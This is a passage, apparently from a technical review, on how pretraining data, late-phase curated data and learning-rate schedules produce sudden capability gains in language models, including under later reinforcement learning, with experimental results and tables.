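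The experiment is strong causal evidence, but the main analysis used only one prompt per task. The model learned to answer different prompts within a task at somewhat different times, so an average over many prompts would rise more gradually. The tasks were also elementary, and all ten models at both 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the repetition task. If frontier models behave the same way, chance should matter little for basic skills and more for skills they can only just learn.

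In artificial tasks, the attention patterns were harder to learn when inputs were longer. In one task, small transformers had to predict a row of cells from the previous row, with each new cell depending on only a few neighbouring cells. They learned this quickly when rows were short, but made no progress in 10,000 training steps when rows had 512 cells. When Baherwani and colleagues steered attention towards the relevant cells, the transformers learned almost immediately. Sudden gains could therefore be more likely in skills that depend on a few details in a long document, though nobody has shown this in a frontier model.

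Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, also report a sudden change that appeared in statistics such as the average length of the words a model wrote, but not in the loss. This is much weaker evidence, because their model had just 3.6 million parameters and learned to write one character at a time from a small collection of Shakespeare.

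### Which jumps came from data?

Most of the famous examples of sudden jumps cannot show whether larger datasets cause them. Wei and colleagues did not plot scores against training dataset size, because many model families used the same number of training examples at every model size. Du and colleagues varied the number of tokens in a further set of 28 smaller models, but all the text came from the same corpus. Like Mayilvahanan and colleagues, they found that models with the same data and the same loss did about equally well, so extra text seemed to matter only because it reduced loss.

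Comparisons between developers' models suggest that data plays a larger role. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA, with 137 billion, performed near chance but a PaLM model with only 62 billion did better. The PaLM model also used less training compute. It may have done better because PaLM's corpus had more code and multilingual text than LaMDA's. But PaLM also differed in its design, including how it split numbers into tokens, and testing each difference separately would have cost too much.

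PaLM's results on questions in Persian suggest that a model can need both the right training data and enough parameters to perform above chance. Models trained on other corpora performed near chance, and so did PaLM models with fewer than 62 billion parameters. A need for both would fit the competition for capacity that Gu and colleagues describe, but PaLM differed from the other models in more than its corpus, so the corpus may not explain its better results.

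The clearest evidence comes from controlled experiments. Wei and colleagues mention one in which models learned a grammatical rule only when examples of it were frequent enough, with model size and compute held constant. In another, by Zhao and colleagues, small models learned to turn statements into questions. For "The dog that can swim has barked", the correct question is "Has the dog that can swim barked?" A model that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front would produce "Can the dog that swim has barked?"

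The questions in the training data fitted both rules. Other sentences hinted at which rule was correct, and Zhao and colleagues varied the share of sentences that favoured the correct rule. Average accuracy jumped from near zero to about 80% when that share reached 10%. But some of the 80 runs at that share still used the wrong rule every time, and a few runs did so even when all the hints favoured the correct rule.

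As in the biography experiment, a larger model can need less of the right data. When Zhao and colleagues mixed exam questions into news text, some runs of a model with 0.5 billion parameters failed and others succeeded with the questions at 10% of the mix. Runs of a model with 1.5 billion parameters split the same way at much lower shares.

Data can also change when a skill appears. In a preliminary test, Baherwani and colleagues trained models with 160 million parameters on artificial sequences before training them on 10 billion tokens of web text. One set consisted of matching brackets and had about 33 million tokens, or 0.3% as many as the web text. The models learned to repeat a word from earlier in the prompt sooner than models trained on web text alone, even counting the extra training. The extra training did not consistently help them continue numbered lists. The evidence is weak because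 the test used only four seeds and results varied widely between runs.

All these controlled experiments used small models, as did the earlier ones on invented biographies, Korean text and comparisons between countries. The largest model with a clear jump due to data was the Korean one, with 1.3 billion parameters. No developer seems to have published an experiment comparing several frontier models that differed only in their pretraining data. Even two such models might not show whether the data caused a jump, because the developer would need to train several models on each corpus, with different random seeds, to rule out luck.

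## How much can a late phase of curated data raise a model's abilities?

A late phase of curated data can raise a model's mathematics scores by tens of points while adding as little as 0.2% to its training compute. These gains overstate how much the model's ability has improved, because they come partly from training on the format of the tests and often on very similar questions. It is not clear whether the gains appear suddenly once the amount of curated data passes a threshold. They flatten out as that amount grows, but the published experiments start at billions of tokens and could have missed a jump at smaller amounts.

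### What changes near the end of training

Near the end of pretraining, developers usually switch to a better mixture of data and lower the learning rate, which sets how far each batch of text moves the model's weights. Either change could improve the model.

*Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) surveys the data mixtures that well-known models use late in training. These usually contain strictly filtered web text, code, mathematics, questions with answers, synthetic textbooks and worked solutions. The change from the earlier mixture can be mild. The small open model SmolLM2 trained on 10 trillion tokens in three stages, the third of which was 74% web text, 16% code and 10% mathematics. It then trained on a final trillion tokens that were 58% web text, 24% code, 14% mathematics and 4% synthetic textbooks. OLMo 2's developers ran the late phase several times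 with the data in different orders, then averaged the weights of the resulting models.

When training Soofi S, for example, Droste and colleagues briefly warmed up the learning rate, kept it at its peak for 20 trillion tokens, lowered it to a hundredth of the peak over the next 5 trillion, and held it there for another 1.6 trillion. Researchers call this pattern warmup-stable-decay. The older cosine schedule instead lowers the rate gradually throughout training.

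The training loss of Soofi S dropped sharply when the late phase began. Droste and colleagues attribute the drop to the new data. That text may simply have been easier to predict, so test scores are better evidence that the model improved.

Two effects determine how much an example influences the finished model. Later training overwrites part of what the model learned earlier, so late examples have an advantage. But a lower learning rate also makes the model learn less from each example. A toy model with a single weight shows how these effects combine:

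1. At each step, the weight moves a fraction f of the way towards the value that would suit the current example.
2. The example's influence on the final weight is f, multiplied by (1 − f) for each later step.
3. If f is always 0.1, the last example has an influence of 0.1, and the example ten steps earlier has an influence of about 0.035.
4. If f falls in a straight line from 0.1 to zero over the last 1,000 steps, the most influential example comes about 100 steps before the end. An example 10 steps before the end has about a sixth as much influence, and one 300 steps before the end has about a twentieth.

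Real language models behave similarly. *Straight to Zero* (2025) measured the loss of finished models on the batches they had trained on. When the learning rate had fallen to zero, loss was lowest on batches from slightly before the end of training. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) inserted the same high-quality data into different tenths of training. The data helped most where the finished model had the lowest loss on its training batches, which can be well before the end.

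### Is it the data or the learning rate?

Lowering the learning rate helps even when the data stay the same. Each batch pushes the weights partly in a useful direction and partly in a random one, and smaller steps let the random part average out. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that lowering the rate improved loss by a nearly constant 2.45%. Diffusion models generate text differently from ordinary language models, so the figure may not carry over exactly.

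*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared a cosine learning rate schedule with warmup-stable-decay, each with and without extra curated data in the last 10% of training. Changing the schedule alone made little difference. Warmup-stable-decay with curated data scored best, but adding the curated data to the cosine run slightly lowered its score. The developers suspect that the cosine schedule had already lowered the learning rate too far for the model to adapt to the new data.

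A much larger set of experiments supports this explanation. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports more than 250 training runs. In one set, a model with 630 million parameters first trained on 200 billion tokens of web text. It then trained on another 21 billion tokens, of which 2.1 billion were mathematics. The researchers varied when the mathematics appeared:

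- When the learning rate fell throughout the 21 billion tokens, the model learned mathematics best if the researchers introduced it earlier and mixed it with web text.
- When the rate stayed constant, the model learned mathematics best if they saved all of it for the end.

Every run in this set trained on the same amount of mathematics, so the learning rate alone reversed the result. In all 19 comparisons of when to start lowering the rate, the best results came from keeping it high when the curated data was introduced, then lowering it over the last 10 to 40% of the curated phase.

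Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, found the same conflict when they sorted a whole corpus from worst to best. With a constant learning rate, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned substantially more from the sorted text than from the same text shuffled. The advantage shrank as they lowered the rate further or over a longer period. They got around this by lowering the rate only moderately and averaging the last few checkpoints, which also reduces randomness. The average benchmark score was then 1.64% better than with shuffled text and an ordinary schedule, which is a useful gain but far from a jump.

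The learning-rate schedule can matter far more for a small amount of specialised data. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) compared lowering the learning rate over the last 10% of training with lowering it throughout. The shorter decay made mathematical text about 28 times as data-efficient, meaning the model needed far less of it to reach the same loss. A developer could therefore take a model past a data threshold by changing only the learning-rate schedule.

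Tests at the end of pretraining may overstate the lasting benefit of lowering the learning rate. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* found that models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters did better after fine-tuning (further training on example answers) if their learning rate had stayed constant during pretraining.

### How large are the gains?

*PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest set of before-and-after results. The team trained seven open models on about 27 billion tokens of web text, mathematics, code, science and chat. The table shows average scores on three sets of competition mathematics problems.

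| Model | Parameters | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | 0.6% | 41.3% | 40.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 2.2% | 36.4% | 34.2 |
| Granite 3.3 | 8 billion | 9.0% | 48.8% | 39.8 |
| Mistral Small | 24 billion | 9.5% | 47.0% | 37.5 |
| Granite 4 H Micro | 3 billion | 13.3% | 46.6% | 33.3 |
| Nemotron-H | 8 billion | 18.0% | 39.5% | 21.6 |
| Granite 4 Micro | 3 billion | 26.3% | 43.0% | 16.7 |

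The gains depended on which subjects were in the mixture. When Runwal and colleagues trained Granite 3.3 on a mixture focused on mathematics, its average mathematics score rose by 27 points, but its average programming score rose by less than one point. Adding code to the mixture raised the average programming score from 2.8% to 10.7%. Adding science raised the score on a graduate-level science test from 19% to 29%, though guessing would give 25%.

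Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in a mid-training study with a better control, a model that continued training on ordinary web text for the same number of tokens. They trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on five mixtures, then fine-tuned them on four tasks. In the largest model, the code mixture reduced loss on Python code by 13%, and the mathematics mixture reduced loss on mathematical word problems by 10%. No other combination of mixture and task changed the loss by more than 2%. Mixtures helped most when their tokens resembled those of the final task much more closely than ordinary web text did. Code and mathematics can benefit most because they differ most from ordinary web text.

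The effect of the share of specialised data also depended on when that data was introduced. In smaller models, a mixture with 80% code worked best when it began early. When it began after 105 billion of the 128 billion training tokens, it did much worse than a mixture with 10% code. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models had become less able to adapt. But by then their cosine schedule had cut the learning rate to less than a fifth of its peak, which could explain at least part of the result.

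A late phase can also damage abilities. After Runwal and colleagues trained Granite 3.3 on shorter documents, its score for finding information in texts of 128,000 tokens fell from 59 to 6. A short phase of training on long documents raised the score to 38, or to 42 when they first averaged the model's weights with those of the original.

### How much compute does a late phase add?

*Closing the Loop* (Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest gains for a model trained from scratch. The model has 1.4 billion parameters and is "looped", meaning it passes each token through the same layers four times. It trained on 210 billion tokens, mostly web text, then on 100 billion tokens of instructions and responses, with an emphasis on mathematics and reasoning. Its score rose from 35.3% to 83.3% on GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems, and by about nine points on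 MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects.

The model used the same number of loops in both phases, so its compute was roughly proportional to its training tokens. The late phase therefore raised total compute to (210 + 100)/210, or about 1.48, times its earlier level. The extra compute alone is unlikely to explain the gain, because Besiroglu and colleagues' scaling law predicts that, for an ordinary model of this size, 100 billion more tokens of the same text would lower the loss by only about 1%.

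Most late phases add much less. Each ratio below is the number of training tokens used by the end of the late phase divided by the number used by its start, excluding any separate phase for long documents.

| Model | Tokens before | Tokens in late phase | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, as trained further by Runwal and colleagues | About 15 trillion | 27 billion | 1.002 |
| Olmo 3 | 5.9 trillion | 100 billion | 1.02 |
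| SmolLM2 | 10 trillion | 1 trillion | 1.10 |
| OLMo 2 13B, counting all four late runs | About 5 trillion | 600 billion | 1.12 |
| Soofi S | 20 trillion | 6.6 trillion | 1.33 |
| Looped model | 210 billion | 100 billion | 1.48 |

The Llama result fits the definition of a data-driven jump best: its mathematics average rose by 34 points with 0.2% more compute.

### Do larger models gain less?

Meta reported in 2024 that annealing on mathematical data clearly improved its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model but made almost no difference to the 405-billion-parameter one. If gains always shrank this way as models grew, late phases of curated data would add little to the abilities of frontier models.

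Newer results suggest that how much a model gains from late data depends more on its existing ability than on its size. In the experiments by Runwal and colleagues, the 24-billion-parameter model gained about as much as the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models that also started with low scores. A 3-billion-parameter model that started with the highest score gained the least. The seven models began between 1% and 26% but all ended between 36% and 49%, so the late data seem to have brought them to a similar level. Llama 3 405B may have gained little because it was already good at the mathematics in the tests. The comparison is imperfect because the seven models also differed in their earlier training.

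*Large-Scale Diverse Synthesis for Mid-Training* (2025) tested a synthetic question-and-answer dataset on models with 1.7, 8 and 16 billion parameters. At every size, models trained on it outperformed those trained on a comparison dataset, and the gap widened during training. The learning rate also seems to matter in larger models. *Scaling and Transferability of Annealing Strategies in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that the best share of training to spend on lowering the rate was the same for small and large models, but the wrong share raised loss more in the large ones.

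None of these models is close to the size of the largest frontier models. If a model's existing ability determines how much it gains, a late phase should add little to a frontier model's school mathematics but could still add a lot to a skill that its earlier training data barely covered.

### Is there a threshold in the amount of curated data?

Runwal and colleagues varied the amount of mathematics and code data given to Granite 4 Micro, the model with the highest starting score in mathematics.

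| Tokens in late phase | Mathematics average | Programming average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% | 1.3% |
| 10.5 billion | 40.2% | 9.6% |
| 15.7 billion | 42.1% | 9.0% |
| 26.2 billion | 42.2% | 8.7% |
| 31.5 billion | 42.4% | 7.6% |

The first 10.5 billion tokens brought 86% of the total gain in mathematics and the best programming score. Further tokens brought smaller gains in mathematics and a slight decline in programming. This rules out a large jump between 10.5 and 31.5 billion tokens for this model. But the scores could have risen either steadily or suddenly during the first 10.5 billion tokens.

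The point of diminishing returns depends on the data and the test. In *Large-Scale Diverse Synthesis for Mid-Training*, scores kept rising as the late phase grew from 40 billion to 190 billion tokens. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) mixed mid-training data into reinforcement learning on mathematics in seven proportions. Larger proportions consistently lowered the loss on held-out text, but some benchmark scores did not improve.

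In a single late phase, the learning rate usually falls as the model sees more curated data, so a sudden rise in scores near the end could come from either change. A better test would be separate runs with, say, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 billion curated tokens. Each run would have the same total length and learning-rate schedule, with ordinary web text filling the rest.

The effect of a late phase can also depend on what the model learned before it. Runwal and colleagues gave Granite 4 Micro the same late data at three points in its training. The model scored 9% or 10% on a hard mathematics competition when it got the data before learning to handle long documents, and 24% when it got the data afterwards. A model may learn more easily from long worked solutions once it can handle long text. However, this was only one model, and it had also received more training by the later point.

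### How much of the gain is new ability?

The 48-point gain on GSM8K comes partly from a better model and partly from learning the chat format used in the late phase. Marchenko and colleagues measured the 35.3% score with five worked examples in a plain prompt, and the 83.3% score with no examples in that chat format. The nine-point gain on MMLU is a cleaner measurement because both tests used five examples, and the researchers found no MMLU training questions in the late data.

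The results from Runwal and colleagues also show signs of this problem. Nemotron-H scored 4% on the graduate-level science test before the late phase, far below the 25% expected from guessing, and 32% after it. Most of that 28-point gain probably came from the model learning to give answers that the marking program could read. The size of the gain also depends on the test. Granite 3.3 improved from 26% to 81% on one set of competition problems, but only from 56% to 74% on GSM8K, although the GSM8K problems are easier.

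Late mixtures often include questions very similar to those in the tests. Mo and colleagues list GSM8K's training questions in the data for OLMo 2, and an expanded version of GSM8K in the data for SmolLM2. The looped model's late data included the training questions of both GSM8K and MATH, a collection of competition problems. The GSM8K questions made up 0.1% of the mixture, or about 100 million tokens if the share refers to tokens. GSM8K's training set has only about 7,500 short problems, so the model probably saw each one dozens of times.

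Repeating text may be especially likely to cause memorisation in a late phase. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that models could tolerate fewer repetitions of the same text when the learning rate began to fall earlier. One possible reason is that the smaller updates at a low learning rate let a model fit the details of repeated examples more closely.

Marchenko and colleagues removed any document that shared a run of 13 words or word fragments with a test question. This catches copied questions but can miss a paraphrase, or the same problem with new names and numbers. Practising on similar problems can teach a real skill, but the resulting score is weaker evidence of how well the model handles unfamiliar ones. New tests help to separate skill on familiar problems from skill on unfamiliar ones. As reinforcement learning went on, two of the models from Runwal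 and colleagues kept improving on a 2026 mathematics competition whose problems appeared only after training had finished. That makes memorised answers an unlikely explanation for those later gains, but it doesn't show how much the late phase itself contributed.

The model may also have had much of the ability already. Marchenko and colleagues took the looped model from before the late phase and gave it 140 steps of reinforcement learning on GSM8K. Its score rose from 35.3% to 47.3% with the same prompt format, although it saw no new worked solutions. A larger version, pretrained on more than 1.2 trillion tokens, went from 36.4% to 79.4% on GSM8K after reinforcement learning on MATH. A low score before a late phase can therefore understate a model's ability. Relatedly, *ReMiT* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found that mid-training moved a model's token probabilities much closer to those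 it had after reinforcement learning.

However, hidden ability doesn't explain everything. When Runwal and colleagues skipped the late phase and went straight to reinforcement learning, three of the four models tested made little or no progress on the hardest mathematics problems. The late data probably taught those models something that reinforcement learning alone could not bring out.

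## Does pretraining data decide whether reinforcement learning works?

Pretraining data can decide whether reinforcement learning works. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own correct answers, so it has to produce some before it can improve. In several controlled experiments, a small change in earlier training data determined whether reinforcement learning produced large gains or none. Some of these changes hardly affected the model's scores before reinforcement learning, so a data threshold can go unnoticed until a later stage of training.

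### Why a model needs some early successes

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers repeats three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, often 8 or 16.
2. A program checks each answer. In mathematics it compares the final result with the known one, and in programming it runs tests. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0.
3. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and answers with below-average rewards less likely.

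If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the question.

The chance of avoiding this is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that gives 16 answers per question, each with a 1% chance of being correct, will get at least one right on about 15% of questions. If the chance is 0.01%, it will do so on about 0.16%. Out of 1,000 questions, the model can learn from about 150 in the first case and one or two in the second.

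Early successes also speed up later learning. In a simple model, the success rate p rises at a speed proportional to p²(1 − p)². When p is small, correct answers are rare and each one raises p by an amount proportional to p, so halving p cuts the speed to about a quarter. The table shows what happens if training lasts just long enough to raise a model's success rate from 1% to 90%.

| Success rate before training | Success rate after training |
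|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.11% |
| 0.5% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 90% |
| 2% | 98% |

Doubling the initial success rate from 0.5% to 1% turns near-failure into success, though few users would notice the difference before reinforcement learning. Real transitions are probably less steep, because questions vary in difficulty and practice on easy questions can help with hard ones.

### How much earlier exposure is enough?

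Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) provide the best-controlled evidence in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems. They generated each problem from a graph showing which quantities depend on which others, and measured its difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations needed to solve it. The same graph could become a story about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. A solution counted as correct only if every step and the final answer were right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

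In the main experiment on exposure, the pretraining corpus contained zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations. The only school problems were the easiest ones, with two operations, and they made up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the corpus. Every model then went through the same reinforcement learning on about 200,000 problems, half about zoos and half about schools, with up to 20 operations.

Reinforcement learning failed to teach the models the harder school problems when exposure was 0% or 0.1%. At 1%, it worked even on problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. This fits the definition of a data-driven jump because all the models had the same size and amount of training.

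The experiment doesn't show how sharp the threshold is, because the shares tested differed by a factor of ten. The 1% figure also depends on which examples the pretraining data contains. In another experiment, 0.1% was enough when the school problems in pretraining covered the full range of difficulty. With that data, the models improved considerably on school problems even when reinforcement learning used only zoo problems.

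The data used in reinforcement learning also mattered. Models with 1% pretraining exposure to the easiest school problems improved little on school problems when school problems made up 0% or 1% of the reinforcement learning data. When they made up 10%, pass@128 on school problems rose by more than 76 points.

### Problems at the edge of competence

Zhang and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the problems used in reinforcement learning. They pretrained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations. Given 128 attempts, it could solve some problems with 11 to 14 operations but almost none with 15 to 20. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on problems from one of four difficulty ranges.

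On problems as easy as those in pretraining, the model succeeded more often on the first attempt, but pass@128 did not improve. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42 points on harder problems, including those with 15 to 20 operations. When the researchers trained the model on problems with 17 to 20 operations, rewards stayed flat and the model made little progress. Zhang and colleagues call the productive range the model's "edge of competence".

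Pretraining data can move that edge. In another experiment, the researchers changed the share of relatively hard problems in the pretraining corpus and kept reinforcement learning the same. With a 20% share, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 on the hardest test problems by more than 22 points. The gain was smaller when the corpus had almost no hard problems, or so many that the model had already learned much of what it needed.

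Zhang and colleagues divided a fixed amount of compute between mid-training, which was next-token training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, and reinforcement learning on the same kind of problem. First-attempt accuracy on problems in that range was best when 20% of the compute went to reinforcement learning. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, it was best at 80%, and combining the two methods beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%. With larger budgets, however, reinforcement learning alone had the highest pass@128 on these hardest problems. Mid-training may therefore matter most when reinforcement learning is short, at least for models that already have some success.

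### Checking and backtracking

The way a model approaches a problem also affects how much it can improve. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained the 3-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.2 on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. For example, 3 × 7 + 5 − 2 makes 24 from 2, 3, 5 and 7. Both models began with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

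Before this training, Qwen was already more likely than Llama to check its results and to backtrack, or abandon an approach that wasn't working. To test whether these habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama on example solutions that contained them. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen, even when all the example solutions were wrong, so the habits mattered more than correct answers. They also mattered more than longer responses, since examples of the same length filled with placeholder text left Llama's final score at 30 to 35%.

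Models can learn the same habits from ordinary text. Gandhi and colleagues sorted mathematical web pages into a set with plenty of checking and backtracking and a set with very little. They used a language model to rewrite both sets in the same question-and-answer format, then trained a separate copy of Llama on 8.3 million tokens from each. After reinforcement learning, the copy trained on the first set matched Qwen, while the other improved only a little.

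This dataset would be less than 0.001% of a trillion-token corpus. Its effect was probably large partly because Llama trained on it just before reinforcement learning. Gandhi and colleagues found that these habits are uncommon even in mathematical web text. But some recent corpora, such as K2-Horizon's, include large numbers of worked solutions, so frontier models probably already have general habits like these.

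In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found the same contrast between Qwen and Llama in ordinary mathematics. Qwen improved substantially with reinforcement learning, while Llama improved slightly or got worse. Llama often gave an answer immediately and then repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

The researchers then trained Llama on 20 billion tokens of mathematical web text before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning led to large gains when the text came from one carefully refined collection, but only marginal gains when it came from another of the same kind. With 220 billion tokens of mid-training, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model matched Qwen after reinforcement learning. Qwen and Llama differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show that data caused the gap. These experiments are much better evidence because they changed Llama's data but not its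 design.

### Knowing every step is not enough

A model can perform every step of a solution and still fail to learn how to combine them. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, turning 48213 into 82134. The other adds three to the first digit and drops any carry, turning 82134 into 12134. Each test problem required two to four operations in sequence, with at least one of each kind.

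Qu trained three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. In one condition, the models learned both operations almost perfectly, but their training data included no examples that combined them. No model solved any of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts at each. In other conditions, Qu added 100 or 300 examples of combined operations. The table shows first-attempt accuracy before and after the same reinforcement learning.

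| Earlier training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both operations, no combinations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, 100 combinations | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| Moving digits only, 100 combinations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Moving digits only, 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |

Qu found an explanation in the training logs for Gemma's improvement from zero, which looks like an exception. Before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts at each, possibly with as few as six correct answers in 128,000. Very few successes can therefore be enough for reinforcement learning to work, at least when they all use the same simple method.

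*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar need for examples. Its models had to solve several small algebra problems in sequence, using each result in the next problem. Once the models had trained on two-part examples, reinforcement learning greatly improved their performance on problems with three to five parts. It brought no improvement when they had seen no examples that combined parts, although they could solve the individual parts.

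### Does reinforcement learning create abilities or amplify them?

These experiments help settle a dispute about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that it mainly amplifies what the base model (the model before post-training) can already do. They compared how models performed on mathematics, programming and visual problems before and after reinforcement learning.

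The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its trained counterpart. The base models could also solve almost all the problems that their trained counterparts could.

A wrong method can produce the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution used valid reasoning. They also found that training a model on solutions written by a stronger model improved pass@k at both small and large k, so their test could detect new abilities.

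Yuan, Chen and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025). As Qu describes the experiment, they taught models individual functions but withheld a combination of them. Reinforcement learning then taught the models the combination, and the skill carried over to new settings.

Zhang and colleagues argue that both findings are correct but apply to different problems. Yue and colleagues used standard tests that pretraining already covers well, whereas Yuan and colleagues used an artificial task that it barely covers. Zhang and colleagues reproduced both patterns in the same model, where pass@128 stayed level on familiar problems and rose on harder ones.

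Qu's framework makes the conditions more precise:

- If a model sometimes solves the whole problem, reinforcement learning makes success more reliable.
- If it can perform every step but rarely combines them, reinforcement learning can teach the combination, provided that some complete solutions appear during training.
- If it lacks a necessary step, it usually needs more training data first.

Studies still differ on how easily models learn to combine skills. *Select and Improve* notes that its results are in tension with those of Yuan and colleagues. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on those skills above 69%, but in almost all cases the models failed on problems that required combining two of them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined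 tasks also improved the individual skills, while practice on individual skills helped less with combined tasks.

The line between creating and amplifying an ability also depends partly on measurement. A model that fails 128 times in a row could still have a success rate of around 2%, since a model with that rate would fail every attempt about 8% of the time. Whether an ability was absent or just very rare makes little difference for forecasting, because in both cases a model that was almost useless at a task can become good at it.

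### Effects that appear only after later training

A change in pretraining data can therefore greatly affect the results of reinforcement learning while barely changing the base model's scores. In Qu's experiment, models that had learned only to move digits scored 0% after 100 combined examples and between 0.1% and 0.5% after 300. On a test with one attempt at each of 100 questions, all of these models would most likely score zero. After reinforcement learning, the models with 100 examples still scored 0%, while those with 300 scored between 17% and 40%.

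Wang and colleagues found two similar effects in mathematics. Copies of a Llama model saved after 70 billion and 100 billion tokens of mid-training scored similarly, but the copy with more mid-training did better after reinforcement learning. In another test, adding long worked solutions to the mid-training data brought only marginal gains at first but significant ones after reinforcement learning, although training also became unstable. The comparison between the saved copies is harder to interpret because the learning rate also fell between them.

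A larger experiment found a hidden difference after fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) pretrained four 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each. One had no special reasoning data, while questions with worked answers made up 20% of the mixture for the other three.

Two of these mixtures were identical except that one added a small, carefully selected collection of long solutions to a much larger and more varied collection. The resulting base models each averaged 64.1%. After the same fine-tuning, the model trained on the small collection as well averaged 51.0% on a harder set of tests, and the other averaged 46.7%.

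There are two reasons for caution. Fine-tuning used the same small collection, so one of the models had already seen those examples. The base models also differed by subject. The one trained with the small collection was about three points worse at mathematics and three points better at programming, which separate scores for each subject would have revealed but the average did not.

Akter and colleagues applied reinforcement learning only to the model pretrained without reasoning data and the one pretrained with both collections. Afterward, the first model averaged 37.9% and the second 56.7%. On a 2024 mathematics competition, they scored 12% and 45%. More fine-tuning did not easily make up for the missing pretraining data. Doubling the first model's fine-tuning data raised its average before reinforcement learning to 34.0%, still below the 37.3% of the weakest model pretrained with reasoning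 data.

These delayed effects could mislead a developer about the cause of a jump. If a new base model scores about the same as the previous one but improves much more with the usual reinforcement learning, the reinforcement learning will appear to be responsible. A safety test of the base model alone could miss the change.

Sampling many more answers would make such changes easier to detect. With 1,000 answers to each of 100 questions, a success rate of 0.01% would produce about ten correct answers. The choice of questions also matters. Gemma failed all 9,600 attempts on Qu's test problems, and its rare successes on the training problems were the only sign that it could improve.

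### How far do these results apply to frontier models?

The 1% threshold from Zhang and colleagues almost certainly doesn't apply directly to frontier models. One per cent of a 30-trillion-token corpus is 300 billion tokens, far more than most specialised subjects have. The models in the experiment had only 100 million parameters, and larger models can learn from rarer examples, as the experiments on invented biographies showed. The small models also trained only on artificial word problems, so they had no other text from which to learn about schools, whereas a frontier model can draw on related material.

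The need for some initial success is more likely to carry over, because it comes from how reinforcement learning works. The studies of models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters and the runs in which Runwal and colleagues skipped mid-training support the broader point that earlier data affect later gains.

Frontier developers can get past this obstacle in several ways. They can sample more answers. With 1,000 per question instead of 16, a model that succeeds 0.01% of the time would get a correct answer on about 10% of questions. They can also start with easier problems, reward correct intermediate steps, or fine-tune the model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning.

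These methods make complete failure less likely in mathematics and programming, where training data and checkable problems are plentiful. A threshold is more plausible in a narrow field where the model can perform the individual steps but has rarely seen them combined. There, a small set of complete examples could be enough for reinforcement learning to start working. Nobody has published a test of this in a frontier model, or varied the amount of earlier exposure finely enough to show how abrupt the change would be.

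## Can small trial runs predict what a change of data will do at full size?

Small trial runs usually predict which of two broad data mixtures will work better for a larger model. They are much less reliable for a data source that the trial model is too small to learn from, and such a source could cause a capability jump in the larger model.

### How developers choose a mixture

Developers can't afford to pretrain a full-size model on every mixture they are considering. Instead, they do many proxy runs, which are small training runs for predicting the result of a much larger one. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, set out a well-known version of this method:

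1. Draw random mixtures of the available sources and train a small model on each.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts a chosen result, such as the loss on web text, from the shares of the sources.
3. Use it to predict the result for many more mixtures. A million predictions take less than ten seconds of processor time.
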